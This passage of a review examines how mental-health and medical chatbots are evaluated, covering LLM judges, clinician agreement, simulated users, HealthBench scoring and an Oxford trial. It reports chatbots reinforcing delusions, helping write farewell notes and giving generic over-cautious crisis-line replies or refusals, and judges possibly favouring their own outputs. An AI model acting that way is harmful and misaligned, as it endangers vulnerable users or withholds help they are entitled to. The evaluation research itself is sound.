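These figures rely on a judge, also Claude Sonnet 5.5, that marks each conversation against 22 criteria. Ten clinicians checked the judge on 30 conversations, in rounds of 10 and then 20, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They decided whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it. The judge matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time.

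Most criteria did not apply to most conversations, however, and alpha was only 0.63. The judge and the majority both rated how well the chatbot had done in only 58 cases, and alpha for these was 0.66. This averages fewer than three cases per criterion, so there is hardly any evidence about how well the judge applies the criteria that rarely come up. The calculation also leaves out 46 cases in which no two of the three clinicians agreed, and these were probably among the hardest.

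Mock and colleagues used the same 30 conversations to choose Sonnet over another judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which may slightly overstate Sonnet's agreement. They also updated the rubric after the two rounds. A new set of conversations, rated with the final rubric, would be a fairer test. Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the 18 chatbots, so it could have favoured its own replies, as judges did in SIM-VAIL.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built the test and ran the analysis, with help from researchers at Stanford University. They have not released the full scenarios because some involve suicide methods or abuse. This is a good reason, but withholding the scenarios makes the results harder for others to check.

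### When clinicians disagree about what is safe

SAFE-Teen's clinicians still disagreed after two rounds of practice and discussion, with an alpha of 0.55. They found it hard to tell a partly met criterion from a missed one, which a clearer rubric might fix. They also disagreed about how much a chatbot should ask about risk before it starts raising concerns unnecessarily. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in the clinicians' values, priorities and assumptions, and cite a 2026 paper by Kiana Jafari and colleagues in support.

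Clinicians often disagree when they rate chatbot conversations. Bentley and colleagues cite MindEval, a 2025 benchmark for mental-health support, as evidence that clinicians can be very inconsistent in judging the quality and helpfulness of chatbots. In the first check of VERA-MH, two clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. In the second, most ratings were unanimous, but the most common disagreement was between the two extremes, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". One reason is that a single fault can change a rating from best to worst.

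Researchers can reduce random error by averaging more ratings, but averaging does not resolve a difference in values. Suppose half the clinicians in a group think a chatbot should ask every sad teenager about suicide, and rate a reply that doesn't ask as 9 out of 10 for danger. The other half think the question is unnecessary in this case and rate the reply 1. The average is 5, a rating that none of them would give. The reliability formula would count all of this disagreement as error, and a judge that rated the reply 5 would seem to match the true score.

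Training can raise agreement by settling such questions in advance. VERA-MH's rubric rates failing to ask about safety when a user may be at risk as highly harmful, but asking unnecessarily as only suboptimal. This is defensible, since a missed suicide risk can be fatal, but it also strongly affects the results. About 45 of the judge's roughly 98 ratings of "high potential for harm" were for failing to clarify the user's risk. A clinician who would sometimes choose not to ask about risk could therefore disagree with many of VERA-MH's most serious ratings while accepting that the judge had followed the rubric correctly.

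Differences in training and rating method may help explain why VERA-MH's clinicians agreed so much better than SIM-VAIL's. For VERA-MH, Spring Health trained six of its own staff to answer specific questions. SIM-VAIL's 27 doctors received an instruction sheet with examples, then rated each reply on a single scale from safe to clearly harmful. VERA-MH's method better tests whether a judge can apply a given definition of safety, while SIM-VAIL's better shows how much doctors differ when they rely more on their own judgement. A developer who reports only the first kind of agreement should also publish the definition, because other clinicians may not accept it.

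### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

Even a perfect judge would give misleading results if the simulated users were unrealistic. Spring Health found early on that its simulated users were too direct and forthcoming. In the 2026 check, clinicians gave the users a median realism rating of 4 out of 5 for how they presented their problems, but only 3 for how they communicated. They mainly complained that the users repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues have since tried to reduce the repetition by helping the simulated users keep track of what they have already written.

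The profiles did not control the users' openness well. Bentley and colleagues told each simulated user to disclose a low, moderate or high amount about their suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from random guessing. Most mismatches were by one level, and clinicians recognised the intended level of suicide risk much more often (71.6%). Still, VERA-MH cannot reliably produce users who reveal little, and these users are the hardest test for a chatbot.

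SIM-VAIL's simulated users seemed more realistic, with an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5, and the doctors rated only 1% of the exchanges "clearly artificial". But the doctors saw one exchange at a time, so they could not have noticed a user who kept repeating the same point. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians rather than teenagers judged how much the simulated users sounded like teenagers. Even if each simulated user is believable, the set as a whole can be unrepresentative. For example, none of VERA-MH's ten user profiles is of someone under 18.

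In an evaluation published in August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. It measured 14 kinds of behaviour that it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, the companies scanned their own users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

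This is better evidence of realism than a clinician's impression, because it draws on how people write to chatbots. Transluce has published a dataset describing these patterns, so other researchers can use it. However, the companies chose what to extract, and outsiders can't compare the patterns with the original chats.

Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the 157 simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often this happens to real users.

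Models still had trouble when a dangerous request looked like a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios reports that replies increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour, for instance by urging the user to get support while writing the note. If a judge gives one overall score, the supportive part might offset the note. Transluce measures the behaviours separately, and VERA-MH bases its rating on the most serious fault, so both are less likely to hide the harm.

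SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen also differ from real use because they reached the chatbots through programming interfaces for developers. The apps that most people use may add their own instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier conversations. Transluce compared the two using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This makes tests through the developer interfaces more credible, though a judge given only the transcript cannot take the banners into account. Transluce could not make the comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer available in the apps.

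### Harm that builds over weeks

Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, that most safety tests are badly designed to detect harm that builds over days or weeks. For example, CounselBench, a benchmark developed with clinicians, mostly assesses single counselling replies. Many multi-turn tests stop after five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges.

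The newer systems test longer conversations, but these are still far too short to close this gap. SIM-VAIL's conversations end after at most ten turns, and those in VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen after 20. Morrin describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A test of 20 exchanges would be less than 2% as long as that.

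Some evidence suggests that conversation length itself affects safety. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In a 40-turn test it published in October 2025, the share of desirable replies from an August version of GPT-5 fell as the conversation went on, while a later version stayed more stable. SIM-VAIL's concern scores also rose from turn to turn, but its simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail. The rise may therefore partly reflect chatbots giving in to pressure rather than ordinary use becoming more dangerous over time.

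A further, more informative SIM-VAIL experiment replaced a chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the original conversation for at least five turns. An early mistake can therefore make later ones more likely, and a judge that rates only the final reply would miss where the problem began.

Rating each exchange separately can also miss patterns that develop over time. SIM-VAIL's judge rates each exchange without the earlier ones as input, so its ratings can't distinguish the first time a chatbot reassures a user from the tenth. A judge given the whole conversation can make that distinction, but it will still miss a pattern spread over separate conversations. For example, if a lonely user talks to a chatbot for an hour every night and gradually stops seeing friends, a judge could correctly rate each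 conversation as supportive and still miss the user's growing isolation.

Researchers have started to study real conversations on this scale. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes two papers, co-written by Jared Moore, that analyse nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, or about 21,000 per person. One concludes that a user may start a delusion, but the chatbot helps to keep it going. Moore's research has relied partly on an organisation that collects chat logs from people who have experienced AI-related psychosis, so the findings can suggest how such delusions develop but not how common they are.

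Morrin also doubts that anyone can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar messages in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may not appear in the text. This limits the clinicians in these studies as much as the language-model judges, since both rate the same transcripts. If a user hides a suicide plan, the clinicians and the judge may agree that the conversation was safe.

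Morrin therefore wants researchers to measure people as well as text. After a conversation, researchers could ask users how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to keep chatting, and later ask how they slept. This would require real participants, as in a clinical trial. For harm that takes weeks to develop, Morrin proposes that users donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records, under strict privacy protection. Researchers could then test whether users whose conversations a judge rated unsafe were later more likely to harm themselves or be admitted to hospital.

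## Expert-written rubrics: HealthBench and MentalHealthBench

In HealthBench and MentalHealthBench, two benchmarks from OpenAI, experts write criteria for individual conversations, whereas VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen use one rubric for every conversation. A language-model judge checks whether a chatbot's reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The criteria can name particular drugs, doses and warning signs, so the score draws on far more expert knowledge than a word list or a similarity model. But because the points are added together, a reply with a dangerous omission can still score well by meeting the other criteria.

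### How points become a score

Each HealthBench conversation ends with a message from the user, and the chatbot writes one reply. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible:

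score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a user who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has been vomiting since yesterday, has badly shaking hands and feels low. They ask what might help. The vomiting and shaking can be signs of lithium poisoning, which can be fatal. The table applies invented criteria to two replies.

| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
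|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care for possible lithium poisoning | 10 | No | Yes |
| Explains common causes of shaking hands | 7 | Yes | No |
| Asks about the dose and other medicines | 6 | Yes | No |
| Responds warmly to the user's worry | 5 | Yes | No |
| Suggests ways to cope with low mood | 5 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 37 | 27 | 14 |

The long reply scores 73% and the short one 38%, although only the short one tells the user about the emergency.

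Changing the weights would not easily fix this, because the most important criterion already has the maximum of 10 points. Even if the experts added a 10-point penalty for failing to mention emergency care, the long reply would still score higher, at 46% to 38%. A stricter rule would give zero to any reply that misses a critical criterion, including the long reply, much as in VERA-MH the most serious fault decides the rating. But a single mistake by the judge could then reduce a good reply's score to zero, so the rule works only if the judge applies the critical criteria reliably.

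*GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one element above another, and that nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence. Its alternative generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the weights easier to defend where a good guideline exists, but guidelines offer less help with responding to a lonely or frightened person. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" still leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate.

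### HealthBench's physicians and its judge

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties worked on it, and a language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations. TechRound reports 48,562 criteria, just under ten per conversation. The judge is OpenAI's own model, GPT-4.1.

To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met certain criteria and compared their decisions with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the judge had a macro F1 of 0.709. The F1 for a label combines how many of the cases with that label the judge finds and how often it is right when it uses the label. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians' labels were "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered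 "met" would be right that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 did much better than such a judge but was far from perfect.

OpenAI also found that the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (55% to 75% in both cases). These figures must come from a stricter measure than simple agreement, because the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases. As with VERA-MH's first judge, this result is weaker evidence for the judge than it may seem.

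The physicians' agreement was also modest. Because they answered "met" so often, agreeing in 77.5% of cases gives a kappa of only about 0.38.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians to find out why they disagreed. Most of the variation in labels (81.8%) depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the reply did much to predict it. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, for only 2.4%. Replacing a few unusual physicians would therefore hardly help, but averaging the views of more physicians on each reply could, as most cases had only two.

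The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest writing scenarios with fewer gaps. This would make the labels more reliable, but real users often leave out important facts, so the test could become less realistic.

Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about asking for more context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, and 19.2% of those about hedging (expressing suitable uncertainty). A rule that gave zero to any response that missed an emergency referral would therefore depend on some of the less reliable labels.

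The physicians' decisions cover only 34 criteria, which OpenAI reuses across many conversations. Physicians also wrote thousands of criteria that each apply to a single conversation, but the check includes none of these, so it provides little evidence about how well GPT-4.1 applies them.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with a similar design, had two groups of physicians mark the same replies against 30 criteria per case, many of them specific to that case. Macro F1 averaged 0.772 between the two groups and 0.759 between GPT-5.1 and the physicians. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A judge can thus agree with physicians nearly as well as they agree with one another and still be much stricter. Strictness is the safer error here, but it means that a model's score is not equivalent to the same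 score from physicians.

Psychiatrists may find it even harder to agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which SAFE-Teen's developers cited on clinicians' values, three certified psychiatrists rated chatbot replies with a calibrated rubric. They disagreed despite similar training and shared instructions.

### Rare dangers in a large average

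HealthBench adds up the points for each reply, then averages the scores over all conversations. This average can hide a failure even if every reply has been marked correctly. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) searched the benchmark for conversations about mental health. A language model picked candidates, and three clinicians reviewed them without seeing the model's labels. The search found 610 mental health conversations, of which only 19 were mainly about suicide or self-harm.

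A chatbot that averages 60% on HealthBench could therefore drop to zero on all 19 conversations and lose only about 0.2 percentage points overall. The loss would be small even on the mental-health subset, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620 and came third of 20 models. If it had scored zero on those 19 conversations and the same on the rest, it would have scored about 0.60 and come fifth.

OpenAI has partly answered this objection. It publishes a separate version of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, which uses the 34 shared criteria for critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. It also reported how far performance falls in the worst cases, which the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) puts at about a third. Readers can learn about some of the dangers from these results, but a developer can still omit them by quoting only the average score.

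Zheng and colleagues tried to correct the scoring itself. Their Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, and increasing credit after that:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21, or 0 if this is negative

The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but their coverage scores ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%. This new score gives replies no credit for a few scattered points. Models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical details of the case.

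It would not catch the lithium mistake, though. All 30 criteria count equally, so a reply that meets 29 of them but omits the one about emergency care would receive about 97% of the credit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not reflect how serious each error is, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

Another option is to score helpful and harmful behaviour separately. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models on 809 kinds of behaviour, each labelled as desirable or undesirable. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. A combined score would obscure the larger gap, and the models'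 ranking changed with the weights. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667.

### When physicians fail the checklist

Zheng and colleagues set their threshold at 10 because physicians met about 10 criteria when they answered the questions themselves. Other physicians graded these answers, which met only 34% of the criteria on average. All 11 models scored higher, even with the stricter GPT-5.1 as the judge.

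The models may have given better answers. But a list of 30 criteria also rewards completeness, and a physician may see no need to mention everything other physicians could think of. A patient might be more likely to follow three clear instructions than fifteen, in which case the physician's answer would be better despite its lower score. Checking a reply's contents against a list cannot show what patients do after reading it.

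The same question arises for HealthBench Professional, a successor for clinical work that OpenAI released in April 2026 along with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* says it covers consultations, documentation and medical research, with conversations written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access. This is good evidence that the model can write answers that meet physicians' written standards, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer if the model replaced the physician.

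### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench on 23 September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance. The new benchmark also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop it.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The conversations range from everyday concerns to emergencies, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. Experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria.

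These figures imply an average of about 4.3 criteria per conversation, less than half as many as in HealthBench. With fewer criteria, a reply is less able to make up for a serious omission with minor virtues. If there were four equally weighted criteria, a reply that missed the critical one would lose a quarter of the points, rather than the tenth it would lose if there were ten. But each mistake by the judge would also affect the score more, and the experts would have to leave out more of what makes a reply good.

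MentalHealthBench's conversations are synthetic, so it also matters whether they resemble real ones. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental-health conversations of up to 20 turns, compared its simulated conversations with real ones between people and AI systems. It describes itself as the first mental-health benchmark to do this. Because MentalHealthBench is open, outside researchers could make the same comparison with its conversations.

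### Whether safety tests reward generic caution

*When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, criticises mental-health tests more broadly. It gives a hypothetical example in which a test that only looks for harm passes two different replies to a user who writes, "I've been feeling hopeless lately." One chatbot expresses sympathy and gives the number of a crisis line. The other reflects the feeling back and gently asks what the user feels hopeless about and since when, as a skilled therapist would.

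CIP also argues that such tests select against the best replies. It reasons that engaging with someone's situation creates more chances to make a mistake, so a developer who optimises for avoiding harm will end up with a chatbot that gives everyone the crisis line. CIP wants developers to keep their "red lines", which mark what a chatbot must not do, and add "green lines" that describe what an excellent reply would do.

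The first part of this argument is convincing, because a pass-fail test of harm cannot give a skilled reply more credit than an adequate one. CIP's evidence for the second part is much weaker and in one respect suggests the opposite. When developers gave models detailed instructions about expert therapeutic practice, the models' average score on a safety test rose from 54.5% to 68.8%. If the test had penalised skilled engagement, the score should have fallen. CIP fairly points out that nobody measured how much the quality of the replies improved, but the result still suggests that skill and safety can improve together.

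Two of CIP's other examples also show chatbots failing rather than tests rewarding caution. In one, a user with signs of mania, including two nights without sleep, asks which city would be best for a new restaurant chain, and most models help her choose. In the other, a user who has washed their hands twenty times in a day asks which soap to use, and many models recommend one. These replies are dangerous because they are too willing to help, and a safety test with a good criterion for each case would fail them. CIP took the first example from an existing safety test.

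Other evidence suggests that not all chatbots have learned to recite a crisis line. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. CIP might answer that counting referrals is the mistake it is criticising, but whether a referral deserves credit depends on the conversation. It matters a great deal to someone in immediate danger, even if it is a poor response to someone who is merely sad.

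Criteria written for each conversation can take account of this. For example, an expert could write four equally weighted criteria for the message about hopelessness: reflecting the feeling, asking what lies behind it, asking directly about suicidal thoughts, and offering suitable sources of help. The generic, cautious reply with the crisis line might meet only the last and score 25%, while a reply that met the other three would score 75%.

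OpenAI's stated aims for MentalHealthBench are close to CIP's on this point. It wants replies that show practical judgement and respect people's agency, in everyday conversations as well as emergencies. The design lets experts reward skilled engagement, but how much this affects the score depends on the points they gave each criterion. To test this directly, researchers could have therapists write a skilled reply and a generic referral for each conversation, then check how often the benchmark scores the skilled reply higher. They could test emergencies separately, since a prompt referral may be the better reply there.

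HealthBench already shows, on a small scale, that a cautious response can receive no credit. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly when users asked about psychiatric medication or clinicians asked about patient care. These refusals scored around zero or below. They would all have passed a test that only checked for harmful statements.

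Scoring a single reply, as HealthBench does, creates a different problem. A therapist may start with one question and discuss sources of help after hearing the answer. If the criteria reward everything a good conversation should eventually include, a chatbot will score best by sympathising, asking three questions and listing several services all at once. Someone in distress could find that harder than a single good question. A judge that rates the whole conversation, as in VERA-MH, avoids this problem.

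Focusing on crises may also give developers less reason to fix subtler problems. Transluce found that newer models still have trouble with less obvious cases, including roleplay about suicide. This fits CIP's view that developers improve what tests measure, though these cases may simply be harder.

### What users and experts ask of a reply

Experts' criteria can conflict with what a user needs. CIP describes a migrant worker in the Gulf who works sixteen-hour shifts, is completely isolated and fears deportation if they seek help. A clinician might reasonably give points for recommending therapy, but for this user that advice could be useless or dangerous. A criterion written for that conversation could reflect this, but only if the expert knew about the risk of deportation.

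In other cases, users and experts may understand the facts equally well and still want different things. Someone who has just lost a parent may want to talk without being asked about suicide, while a clinician may think the question is worth the discomfort. OpenAI also looked at users' perspectives on mental health, but experts wrote the criteria, so the score measures what experts want. A high score is therefore evidence that a reply meets professional standards, but much weaker evidence that users will feel understood or come back for help.

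Replacing experts' criteria with users' preferences would create the opposite problem. The user who asks about soap wants to know about soap, and the user with the restaurant plan wants encouragement. CIP itself wants to combine clinicians' knowledge with the views of people from different communities and countries. It admits that any definition of a good reply reflects its writer's values, and that a test designed in Massachusetts may not suit people in Ouagadougou or Seoul. MentalHealthBench is less parochial because its experts come from 22 countries, but they are all clinicians.

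Developers could keep the difference visible by having users and experts each choose between the same two replies and reporting both sets of choices next to the benchmark's own. Where all three agree, the score is well supported. Where the score matches the experts' choice but not the users', developers could check whether the users had overlooked a danger or the experts had overlooked something about the users' lives.

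### A developer that writes its own test

OpenAI chose the topics and the judge for HealthBench, and it uses the benchmark to assess its own models. In October 2025, it also announced that, by its own assessment, an update to ChatGPT had reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental-health experts contributed to that work, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines an undesirable reply as one that falls short of "our desired behavior", so the percentage depends on the company's own definition.

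This need not involve dishonesty. A company is more likely to test for problems it is already working on than for ones it has not noticed. It also knows better than anyone else which responses meet the criteria, and can train its models accordingly. Anthropic and Meta also report HealthBench results, so these rivals face some of the same temptation.

Flathers and colleagues, who work at a Boston hospital and had no outside funding, provide the best independent evidence on HealthBench. They first reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-4.1 on the hardest conversations almost exactly (0.157, compared with OpenAI's 0.16). They then tested 20 models on the mental-health subset, using judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

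The three judges ranked the models almost identically, and none clearly favoured its own company's models once the researchers corrected for how strict each judge was. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest score (0.627), even with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it was statistically tied with four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.624). Any advantage OpenAI's test gives its own models was too small to put them clearly ahead here.

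The judges differed more in strictness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores 0.122 higher on average than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between the first- and fifteenth-ranked models, so a hospital that required a minimum score would also have to specify the judge.

In three model families, the newest model scored lower than its predecessor, although all three families had improved on general benchmarks. Kimi K3 was 0.059 below Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 was 0.029 below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.014 below GPT-5.5, though the last difference was marginal. Unlike many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined, this score does not simply rise with general capability. This is useful discriminant evidence, but it does not show whether the newer models are worse for users or just write replies that match the criteria less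 well.

This study was only partly independent, because the conversations, criteria and weights all came from OpenAI. The three clinicians judged whether conversations were about mental health but did not rate the models' replies, so their agreement on which conversations belong in the subset is not evidence that the criteria reward the right things. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that any model is safe or effective for mental-health support.

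The same team has shown that outsiders can check an open benchmark cheaply. For a sample of MentalHealthBench's conversations, researchers could ask clinicians with no connection to OpenAI to rank several replies without seeing the criteria. If the benchmark ranked the replies similarly, that would support the experts' criteria and weights as well as the judge. The most useful replies would be pairs like the two about lithium, where one is fuller and kinder but only the other contains the warning.

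## A randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers

A warning about lithium poisoning only helps a patient who notices it and acts on it. Instead of scoring replies, researchers at the University of Oxford measured what people decided after consulting a chatbot, then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which they first released as a preprint in 2025. (Andrew Bean also led the survey of 445 benchmark papers.)

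The chatbots named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time when given a written case directly. People using the same chatbots named one about a third of the time, less often than people who mostly used a search engine.

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined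 lists became the answer key.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314), which searches the internet before answering. The 301 people in the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group.

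For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The researchers preregistered the human experiment, publishing their analysis plan beforehand so that they could not switch to a more striking outcome later without readers being able to tell. They added the tests of chatbots without human users after preregistration.

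### Three scores for each chatbot

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, chatbot alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition, people | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Relevant conditions per response, people (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Right level of care, chatbot alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
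| Right level of care, people | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

*ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a heise online news report on the trial, gives the control group's percentages. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Combined with the control group's percentage, this implies that the chatbot users named one about 33.5% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags".

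Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, since someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason will still see a doctor. The chatbots made no significant difference to this choice. About 43% of all responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes chatbots as "less helpful than search engines for medical advice", which is true of naming conditions but not of choosing the level of care.

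The drop from 95% to a third in identifying conditions probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the chatbots. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so a chatbot that listed six possible conditions would have had more chances to name a correct one than a person, who named 1.33 on average. The question about care allows a fairer comparison because it had a single right answer for both. On that question, the chatbots averaged 56.3% alone and people using them about 43%, and the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Because the chatbots alone were wrong about care nearly half the time, many people would have received bad advice even if they had described every symptom and followed every recommendation.

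### Where the right answer got lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, averaging about 69%. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost because a relevant condition never came up, and another 35 because people did not include it in their answers.

The condition might not come up, for one reason, because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

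The chatbots also made mistakes. In two cases they focused on a minor detail in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and in two they gave a correct answer but added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. One chatbot told a user in Britain to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The most alarming example comes from the headache scenario, in which the student is bleeding around the brain. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. Bean and colleagues present the two answers as inconsistent, but GPT-4o may have responded sensibly to this difference between the messages. Its mistake was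 to recommend rest to the first person without asking how the headache had started.

Even when the right condition came up, people struggled to recognise it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including a user with the kidney-stone scenario who corrected an early misunderstanding by Llama 3 and reached the right answer.

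Some of this loss may come from how people understood the question. Someone who read two possibilities might have written down only the more convincing one, although copying everything the chatbot suggested would have scored about 69%, well above the control group.

Participants did not seem to realise that the chatbots had worked badly for them. Those who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions, but were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

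### Better questions or better-informed users

Several commentators think the chatbots should have asked more questions. The American Academy of Family Physicians' commentary *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) argues that patients may not know which information is relevant, so chatbots must learn to ask for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar case and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

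*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that the failure comes from how developers train language models. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the text it is given, which does little to train it to detect a missing symptom, and later training rewards replies that people find helpful. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) would rather teach the public how to use these tools. The habit of always mentioning where a pain is and when it began, for example, might have helped in both the gallstones and the headache conversations. But people can't learn in advance every symptom that might matter, so chatbots will still need to ask about symptoms.

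Neither remedy would be enough if people still failed to recognise the right suggestion. Even if better questions led the chatbots to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, people would be right only about 46% of the time if they still named one about half as often as the chatbots did. That is roughly the same as the control group. Better questions might also let a chatbot offer one well-supported suggestion instead of several weak ones, which would make the choice easier, but a trial would have to test that directly.

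### Whether cheaper tests predicted the results

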